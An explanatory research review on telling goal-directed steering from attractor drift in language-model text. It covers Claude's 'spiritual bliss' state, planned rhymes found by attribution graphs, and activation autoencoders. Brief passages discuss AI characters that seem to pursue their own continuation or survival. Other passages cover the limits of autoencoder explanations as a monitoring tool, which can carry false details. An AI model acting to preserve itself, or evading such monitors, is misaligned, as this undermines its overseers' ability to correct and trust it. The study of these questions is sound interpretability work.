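# Represented Future States as a Test for Goals versus Attractors in Language Model Text

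## Goals, attractors and the proposed test

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. To write with it, a program selects a piece using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The resulting text often portrays a speaker, such as an assistant answering questions, a detective in a story or a patient in a practice interview. Some of these speakers keep returning to the same theme or finding reasons to continue the conversation, whether it began with tax law or poetry.

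Text could reach a particular state in two ways. The speaker may be steering toward the state, meaning that something in the computation singles it out beforehand and favours words that lead to it. Or the text may drift there without anything singling the state out, the way rainwater collects in the low corner of a yard, in which case the state is an attractor. Goals and attractors can be hard to tell apart from the text alone, so the proposal is to look inside the network for activity that represents the future state before the text gets there and that helps to choose the words on the way. A goal should come with such a representation and an attractor should not, though neither expectation is obviously correct.

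### Text generation as a loop

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the procedure in two lines:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax( z(sₙ) / T )

sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

Here sₙ is the text so far, n tokens long. The network computes z(sₙ), a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the tilde means that the program draws the next token, yₙ₊₁, at random with those probabilities. T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Near zero, the program almost always draws the top-scoring token, and higher values make the other tokens more likely. The second line appends the new token, and the longer text becomes the input for the next round. Only the text changes between rounds, while the network's weights, the numbers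 that training adjusted, stay fixed.

A process that takes its own output as its next input is a dynamical system. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that such a system settles into from many starting points and tends to stay in. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. For example, a ball dropped anywhere on the slopes of a valley rolls to the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the slopes are its basin. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites an example of a cycle from Wang and colleagues, who had a model paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, until the wording alternated between two versions. Repetition loops, in which a model writes one phrase over and over, are another example.

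Farid points out that this vocabulary does not fit text exactly. The state of the loop is the whole text so far, and the text only grows, so strictly speaking the loop never returns to an earlier state. Claims about attractors in generated text are therefore claims about its recent tokens. Farid also lists basins of attraction in text generation as a conjecture that nobody has yet measured. Some states are metastable, meaning that they hold a process for a very long time without being attractors, and a transcript of thirty turns is too short to distinguish them from attractors.

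Ko and Geiping did find something basin-like. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics, converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers, and subtracted the topic average so that the vectors reflected manner more than subject. The debates started in a shared region of this space and separated into one region per model. The same thing happened when a neutral role replaced the roles of supporter and opponent, and three repeats of selected debates ended in comparable regions. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above one for every model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The score divides the mean squared distance between two models' final replies by one model's own spread, and this ratio exceeds one for any two clouds of points. Two identical clouds would score two, and four of the eight models score less than that.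 The plots and the repeats are better evidence, and Ko and Geiping's term, "attractor-like", is about right.

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) tests how firmly such states hold. Kaplanski fed a small OpenAI model its own output for 30 steps, inserted foreign text at a chosen step, and checked whether the run ended outside its original cluster of texts. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs ended outside their original cluster after 400 tokens of foreign text. When the loop kept its full history, 1,500 tokens displaced 75 to 80% of runs. But random sampling alone caused two runs of the same prompt, with no foreign text, to end in different clusters about 35% of the time, so a single run that leaves its original cluster or returns to it proves very little.

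### The character and the network

It matters whether a goal is attributed to the character in the text or to the network that computes the text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a dialogue agent as playing a single character or, in a more nuanced view, as a superposition of many possible characters. In both views, the character is the speaker the text portrays, and the network could as easily compute a different speaker. *Large Language Models*, a page hosted by Imperial College London, makes the same distinction between a simulator and its simulacra, terms from a blog post by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to quite different characters.

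A character in a language model's text can have a goal in the same sense that Captain Ahab is after the whale. The character has that goal within the story even if the network picked each word without regard to where the story was heading. The proposed test is stricter because it requires something in the network's own activity to function as the goal.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made "attractor" a common word for this behaviour with an observation in its May 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4. Its researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and let them talk. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Profuse mutual gratitude followed, then spiritual and poetic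 language. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or "silence" in the form of empty space. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" occurred in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

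Retellings tend to inflate the system card's numbers. Ko and Geiping, for instance, apply "upward of 90%" to the whole progression, while the system card gives 90 to 100% only for the initial shift toward philosophy and uses "most" for the rest.

The state also appeared outside free conversation, in automated audits where another system gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. One began with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering and ended in short Zen-like phrases. Later models settled on other topics. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's repeat of the experiment, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). Each model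 seems to have its own destination, which suggests that the destination comes from training but leaves open whether it is a goal or an attractor.

The convergence between two copies of a model in conversation could plausibly be a pure attractor. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described the copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". Ko and Geiping relate a fuller explanation, in which each copy reflects back a slightly intensified form of its partner's positive tendencies and the small increases compound over the turns. If that is the whole mechanism, neither copy ever needs to represent where the exchange will end. However, this explanation is so far only a hypothesis, and Ko and Geiping regard the phenomenon as still poorly understood.

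### Why behaviour does not settle it

The usual behavioural evidence for a goal is that a system reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. A system with an attractor does both by definition. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by these two marks and grants that dynamical systems theory already calls this a system with attractors. The definition covers a ball in a valley as well as a team of builders who put back each morning the walls that someone removed overnight. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the same problem, accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting subclass. Harder disturbances might help tell goals from attractors. A barrier halfway down the slope stops a ball, whereas a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. But *The ground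 of optimization* places a sequence of systems between the bare ball and the ball with a robot, so robustness comes in degrees and no particular degree marks the start of a goal. Claude Opus 4 arrived in the same state from idle chat and from a criminal planning task, which is consistent with either a goal or an attractor.

The same essay describes another difference, internal to the system, which it calls retargetability. A robot with the goal of moving a vase stores the vase's destination in a few memory registers. Changing those registers makes the robot deliver the vase somewhere else, just as competently. A comparably small change to a ball and a valley generally won't make the ball roll to a new place, because the whole shape of the valley determines where the bottom is. If a character's steering resembles the robot's, the network should contain something like those registers.

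### The three conditions

The proposal turns that thought into a definition. A continuation target is a future state of the text that meets three conditions.

1. Encoding: the network's activations carry information about the future state before the text reaches it.
2. Use: changing that information changes both the arrival and the tokens on the way.
3. Target: the state is one that the process selects for, and not merely one that it expects.

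The test depends on an attractor meeting none of the three conditions. Rainwater drains to the low point of a yard without a map of the yard. If text drifts in the same way, each round of the loop responds to the text already there and adds a token that makes the next round slightly more likely to continue in the same direction. No activation has to represent where the drift ends, so an experimenter would have no such representation to find or alter, and there would be no selection either. Whether the activations actually lack such a representation when text drifts is an empirical question.

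### Where to look, and with what

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network holds a vector at each token position, and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Farid writes this as xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + f(xˡ), where l is the layer number. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the values that it and the layers take during a run are called activations. A mechanism called attention lets the update at one position use the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position. A representation that forms at the eighth token can therefore influence every token after it.

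Locating such a representation requires specifying a layer, a token position and something to look for there. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) specifies all three and looks for a feature, which is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable concept. Features are hard to identify in raw activations, which tend to mix many concepts together, so researchers train an auxiliary model to re-express the activations as a long list in which most entries are zero for any given input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a kind called a transcoder. To find out what a feature stands for, they read the texts that activate it most and check which vocabulary tokens it makes more or less likely.

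The standard tool for testing the encoding condition is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on a prompt's activations to predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length or the characters chosen for a story. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but no one would call that planning.

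Testing the use condition requires intervention. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces an activation with one from a different run and observes the effect on the output. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, apply both probing and patching to the same models because the two methods can give different results. Steering means adding a chosen vector to an activation during generation. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compute this vector by taking the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme on one sound and subtracting the average for another sound. They multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it to the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They don't intervene at any later token, so any change later in the text must result from that single intervention.

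### The two halves of use

Hanna and Ameisen split the use condition in two. Forward planning means that an early representation causes the network to produce a specific later word. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the network may already have an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas". If deleting it prevents "Austin" from appearing later, that is forward planning. The word "is" provides no evidence of the plan, because one can write it after "The capital of Texas" without knowing what the capital is.

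In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before the later word so that the later word fits. For example, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" leads to the noun "accountant", but an article comes first, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. To write "an", the network needs some information about "accountant" before that word appears.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this in the Qwen-3 family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them got "a" right most of the time, but "a" is the more common article, and the smallest models always wrote it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model was reliable on "an", with a recall above 0.8. In that model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Setting such features to zero in cases that a model got right lowered the probability of "an", and multiplying them by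 five in cases that it got wrong raised it. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default, without relying on the noun.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" direction raises the score of "an" directly, with no intermediate step. When they repeated the intervention with the model's other features frozen, the effect was much weaker. Most of the influence runs through separate features that promote one article or the other. This is backward planning with only one word of preparation. The planned rhyme, in which the last word of a line of verse affects the wording before it, is the longer-range case.

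Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean only the creation of the early representation, and they add the causal requirement in their definition of successful planning. In this report, forward planning always includes the causal requirement, and the encoding condition requires only that the representation be present.

### Targets, forecasts and staying in the conversation

The "accountant" case meets the encoding and use conditions but does not settle whether the target condition is met. The network may encode only a forecast that the next noun will be "accountant", with no preference for that noun, and write "an" because "an" usually precedes it. Probes, patching and steering can show that a representation exists and has downstream effects, but they do not directly show whether the network would have favoured the represented state over an equally likely one.

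A target can be a word, a rhyming sound, the answer to a sum, a scene in which the murderer confesses, or a mood. Self-continuation is the special case in which the target is a future where the character is still present and speaking. Spiritual bliss in Anthropic's transcripts could be a target without being self-continuation, since it doesn't require the speakers to last, and several transcripts trail off into silence. When Anthropic gave the copies the option to end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, with thanks and a natural close, before the spiritual phase had begun. If anything, that is evidence against self-continuation, although offering an exit also changes the situation. In the other runs, the experimental setup fixed the length at 30 turns, so the fact that both characters were still talking at turn 30 is not evidence either way.

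A character's statements do little to show whether the model represents a future state. *Large Language Models*, the Imperial College page, describes a dialogue agent that seems concerned for its own survival as playing an AI under threat, a stock science fiction character that must occur many times in the training data. The agent could produce the same words with or without a representation of the character's future presence. Checking for that representation is also harder than in the "accountant" case, because "accountant" corresponds to particular tokens with scores that a researcher can use to check a feature, while no token corresponds to the character still being present fifty turns later.

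## The planned rhyme in Claude models

Like "accountant", the last word of a rhyming couplet is a future state that a researcher can tie to particular tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With the top-scoring token chosen at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

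The network could have written this line by choosing sensible words one after another and dealing with the rhyme only at the last one, or it could have settled on "rabbit" beforehand and written a line that leads there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the study set out to show that the model doesn't plan, but found that it does. This makes it less likely that the researchers saw a plan in the data because they wanted to find one.

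### How an attribution graph is built

They used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector at each position with a bank of artificial neurons. Neurons mix concepts much as raw activations do, so Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, which has features where the MLPs have neurons:

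aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹ˡa¹ + D²ˡa² + … + Dˡˡaˡ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, and aˡ lists how active each feature of that layer is. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. ŷˡ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output, computed from the features of all layers up to l. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to shrink the gap between ŷˡ and the real output, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which typically about a hundred were active on a given token.

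Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement predicted the same top next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLPs. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

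With attention frozen, along with the network's rescaling steps, features influence one another linearly. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so a researcher can see how much each source contributed. An edge covers only the direct effect. If s influences t through a third feature, the graph contains a path of two edges.

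Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes", for example three features that all respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening on that model. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". They chose their labels and groupings before measuring any such effect, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the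 results.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

For the couplet, Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from the word "rabbit" and found important contributors active on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features active at the word "it" switch on features for rhymes in "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features on the newline for candidate last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then feed features at the end of the second line that promote the token "rabbit". Other features promote earlier sounds in the word, such as the "ab" of "grab".

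The sound features may not match their labels exactly. In a joint review by five organisations that had worked with the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that models finding a rhyme for "bent" use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as dedicated features for "-ent". The reviewers can't tell whether the network combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one rhyme concept into pieces.

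To test whether "rabbit" also affected the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the word "like". This graph included the same "rabbit" features on the newline. They help activate a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and promote "like".

The interventions support this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives the new ending as "a powerful habit", in place of "like a starving rabbit". The word "like" disappeared, as we would expect if the last word shapes the words leading to it, because hunger can be a habit but can only be compared to a rabbit.

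Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the position of the intervention matters. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature that they had found in a different poem, at one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect. This is good evidence that adding a "green" vector doesn't just make the word "green" more likely. If it did, adding the vector right before the last word should have worked at least as well.

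The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". These lines fit the injected word but lose the rhyme. Others are clumsier, such as a bot "who loved to chat like a rabbit". One of the lines shown as a success ends in "a timid hare", so either the feature represents something closer to the animal than to the word, or the success count is slightly too high.

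The 70% measures how well an artificial plan works once someone has inserted it, not how often the network makes a plan of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have had no features for the words the network was planning in the other poems, or that the network may not always plan. If the transcoder lacked those features, half underestimates how often the network plans. If the network sometimes doesn't plan, it can reach a rhyme with or without a plan, and the finished line doesn't show which happened. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, so failing to find a planned-word feature is poor evidence that there was no plan.

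The couplet is also a selected case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they call their case studies "existence proofs". The couplet shows that planning happens in at least one production model, but not how often it happens.

### What the graphs leave out

The graph's largest omission is how the network computes its attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. Information can travel from the newline to the end of the line only through attention, so the graph shows that "rabbit" information reached the last word but not why the network attended to the newline there. In some prompts this omission hides the whole mechanism. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the next word, "Sally", back to the first "Sally" but doesn't show how the network located it. Ameisen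 and colleagues also hold attention fixed during their interventions, so their results miss any effect a changed feature would have had by redirecting attention.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) partly filled this gap. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, computes a score for how strongly one position should draw on another. The paper splits that score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For "Aunt Sally", the heads that matter combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. But the researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all the heads to make the model lose the name. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, a plan could survive an intervention on one of its routes.

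The graph may also contain paths that the original model doesn't have. Ameisen and colleagues call this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. A chain of several steps, such as the one from "rabbit" through the comparison features to "like", is therefore less certain than a single edge.

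The interventions don't always catch this. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes. By that standard the couplet result holds up well, because both the last word and the wording before it change. The evidence that the comparison features link the two is weaker.

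The error terms also limit what the graphs can explain. They feed other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning, so researchers can't trace a path back past them. For an obfuscated malware request, almost all the nodes on the prompt were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal. Graphs also show only active features by default. If the network controls its output by keeping a feature inactive, the graph omits that feature unless the researcher already suspects it and adds it.

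Finally, each graph covers one token on one prompt. Anthropic estimated that understanding a graph takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers returned to the carrot with a larger model and a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

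L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to h. By the end, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation among activations.

This objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. They are readable because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. The summaries matter for the couplet because the prompt that produced them asked which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer therefore learned from the start to write about upcoming text.

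For the newline after "grab it" in Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer's paragraphs repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. On its own, this is weak evidence that the activation encodes a rabbit, because a verbalizer could infer one from an activation that encodes only a carrot, a grab and children's verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer might add information that the activation doesn't contain.

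So they tested the explanation by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, gave them a direction for steering, which they added to the activation at the newline only, in one layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5 and above, the line no longer ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most frequent endings and were about equally common. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

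Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%, and they note in the appendix that fewer than 80% of the lines ended in either word. Some of the others were garbled. One continuation was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and another added a remark in brackets that the context was meant to be slightly humorous. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the line as ending in "mouse" about half the time. That is probably too high, since two equally common words that together end fewer than 80% of the lines can each end at most about 40%.

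In a stricter version of the experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, and Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the autoencoder was trained on the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be only partly preserved when the activation is translated into English and back. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give some support to the first suggestion. They injected a concept at layer 12 of an open 8-billion-parameter model, and a verbalizer trained on layer 24 described the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 activations than from layer 24 activations.

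The steering may also have simply made the word "mouse" more likely, since both "mouse" and "house" appear throughout the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern and answer it with a different experiment. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. After an edit that changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no odd numbers. This shows that such edits can work through their meaning. But the setting is brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld have a more modest reading that would also cover the couplet, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds much as it would if the prompt had contained that content.

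### Invented details

The explanations also contain false claims. One paragraph for the couplet's newline includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", but the prompt mentions no jacket. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses this as its example of a hallucination. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore read the explanations for repeated themes. The rate of false claims did not fall during training.

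Reconstruction only weakly penalizes such errors. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true explanation of an activation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other activations. It won only 56 to 64% of comparisons against fluent rivals with one, two or four falsified claims, where chance is 50%. An explanation can evidently be specific enough to identify its activation and still contain false details.

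Changes to training can partly fix this. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, though supervision throughout training made the explanations vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train with a distribution of activations that fit an explanation instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of invented claims. But both groups check claims against text the model has already read. "The line will end in rabbit" is about text the model has not yet written, so it can't be checked this way, and evidence for plans has to come from interventions.

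### How far the rhyme meets the conditions

If each word of the second line is one token, "like" is the fourth token after the newline and "rabbit" the seventh. The couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the encoding condition over that whole distance, since features for "rabbit" are active on the newline, before the model has written any of the six words in between. The features encode only a shortlist of possible last words, including "habit", and there is no sign of a draft of the line. For Opus 4.6 the distance is the same, but the evidence is weaker because it rests on a verbalizer that had learned to write about upcoming text and on an edit that worked about half the time.

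The forward half of the use condition also holds over seven tokens in Haiku. Suppressing the representation changes the last word, and inserting another one usually makes the line end on the inserted word. The backward half holds over a shorter stretch, at "like", three tokens before "rabbit". The 70% figure across the 25 poems counts only last words. The rewritten lines suggest that the words before them changed to fit, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report how often. The backward evidence is weaker still in Opus 4.6, because the "ferocious mouse" line differs from the original only in its last two words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a stricter definition, which requires the early representation to influence every token up to the planned one, and tracing "like" alone cannot establish that.

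The newline in Haiku behaves somewhat like the memory registers of the vase-moving robot. A small change to the activations there changes how the line ends, and the network writes a mostly sensible line leading to the new ending. But the experiments follow this register for only one line of verse, and it remains open whether "rabbit" is the network's goal or only its prediction. Ma and Rui have used activation patching to look for a similar register, which they call a "causally active planning site", in open models.

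## A future word encoded but not used

The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both the encoding condition and the use condition. In most of the open models that researchers have tested, the coming rhyme meets only the encoding condition. A probe can read it from an activation that has almost no influence on which rhyme the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 shows how this can happen. If the current number is x, the number k steps later is x + 2k. A probe that finds x in the activations can compute the future number by learning to add 2k, so its success shows only that the activations contain the current number. A probe would succeed just as easily on a model that prints one token forever, on a repetition loop, or on any text whose beginning determines its continuation.

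In a rhyming couplet, a first line that ends in "fright" largely fixes the sound at the end of the second. Even a network that never looked ahead would need a record of "fright" to find a rhyme when it reached the last word. If a probe reads "-ight" from an activation, it may have found a plan for the second line or just a record of the first.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between encoding and use in stories, where Dong and colleagues had taken successful probing as evidence of planning. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. From the activations at the prompt's last token, a probe could predict which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores (where 1 means no errors) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B and about 0.6 in two of the Qwen-3 models. They then replaced the activations at that token,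 in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. A plan could extend over several tokens, and then replacing the activations at one would not be enough. But the wording shows no sign of a plan either, since "a small, curious" fits a squirrel as well as a fox.

### The rhyme at the line break

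Ma and Rui looked for the same gap in couplets, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the newline that ends the first line. The word came eight tokens later on average. As a control, they trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight tokens these probes did no better than guesses from token frequencies alone. The newline probes on couplets did far better. They also beat probes at the first token of the second line, by a margin that grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

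The control shows that activations don't generally contain the word eight tokens ahead. It does not show that the newline contains a plan, because a couplet, unlike most ordinary text, has a cue that narrows down the later word. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that the newline simply attends to "fright" and picks up its sound, without anything later in the line using it.

So they used patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", copied the activation at one token and one layer from the second run into the first, and counted how often the line the model then wrote rhymed with "fear". Each rate comes from five such pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each.

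In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline redirected the rhyme most often at layer 33, at a rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because rates for the five pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff.

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the newline strongly affected the rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme at every layer, while patching the newline did almost nothing, although the probes could read the rhyme there. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline's activations in all layers at once, the rhyme changed in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, 1% in Qwen3-32B, 2% in Llama-3.1-70B and 0% in Gemma-3-12B. Steering vectors gave the same pattern of results.

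### Five attention heads

Information about the rhyme must pass from the last word to the newline through attention. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the newline had no measurable effect, so Ma and Rui ranked the heads by their attention weight from the newline to the last word. Three heads, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, attend almost exclusively to that word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99.

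Replacing the outputs of these three heads together still did almost nothing. Replacing those of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter version of the experiment patched only the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the newline, and inserted these outputs into an otherwise unmodified run. This isolates the route from the last word through the heads to the newline. The five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline activation. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing MLP outputs at the newline.

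It is unclear why three heads do nothing while five produce most of the effect. Adding more heads doesn't help, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen. Five prompt pairs are too few to show that the same heads carry the information for every rhyme. But the experiment does show that the newline gets its information from heads that copy it from a word the model has already read.

### One word ahead

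The "accountant" case is a cleaner test of planning, because the prompt describes an accountant without containing the word. The smaller Qwen-3 models, which were unreliable on "an", may still have encoded the noun. Hanna and Ameisen show this most clearly with a related task, in which a model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" because one dog remains. The smallest models wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction, but the result did not influence the verb.

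The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters fall in between. They have features for the planned noun, and boosting these features made "an" much more likely, so the connection from noun to article exists. But far fewer of these features were active when the models wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". A network can therefore encode a future word and have the connections to use it, but represent the word too weakly to change the text.

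Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why planning comes late. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake does not make the following word harder to predict. Training that uses the model's own output, where a wrong article stays in the text, may put more pressure on the model to plan.

Even in the largest of these models, the ability is inconsistent. They did poorly on the Spanish equivalent, choosing "el" or "la" before a noun, and few planning features were active. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like the one for "accountant" in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The models seem to learn how to fit earlier words to a planned one separately for each kind of sentence.

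### Rhymes fetched at the end of the line

The Qwen-3 models mostly skip the backward step when they write couplets. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the models continue from first lines such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which the 14-billion-parameter model followed with a line ending in "the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that typically precede the end of a line of verse become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Rhyme features for "-ayed" then become active and promote "laid".

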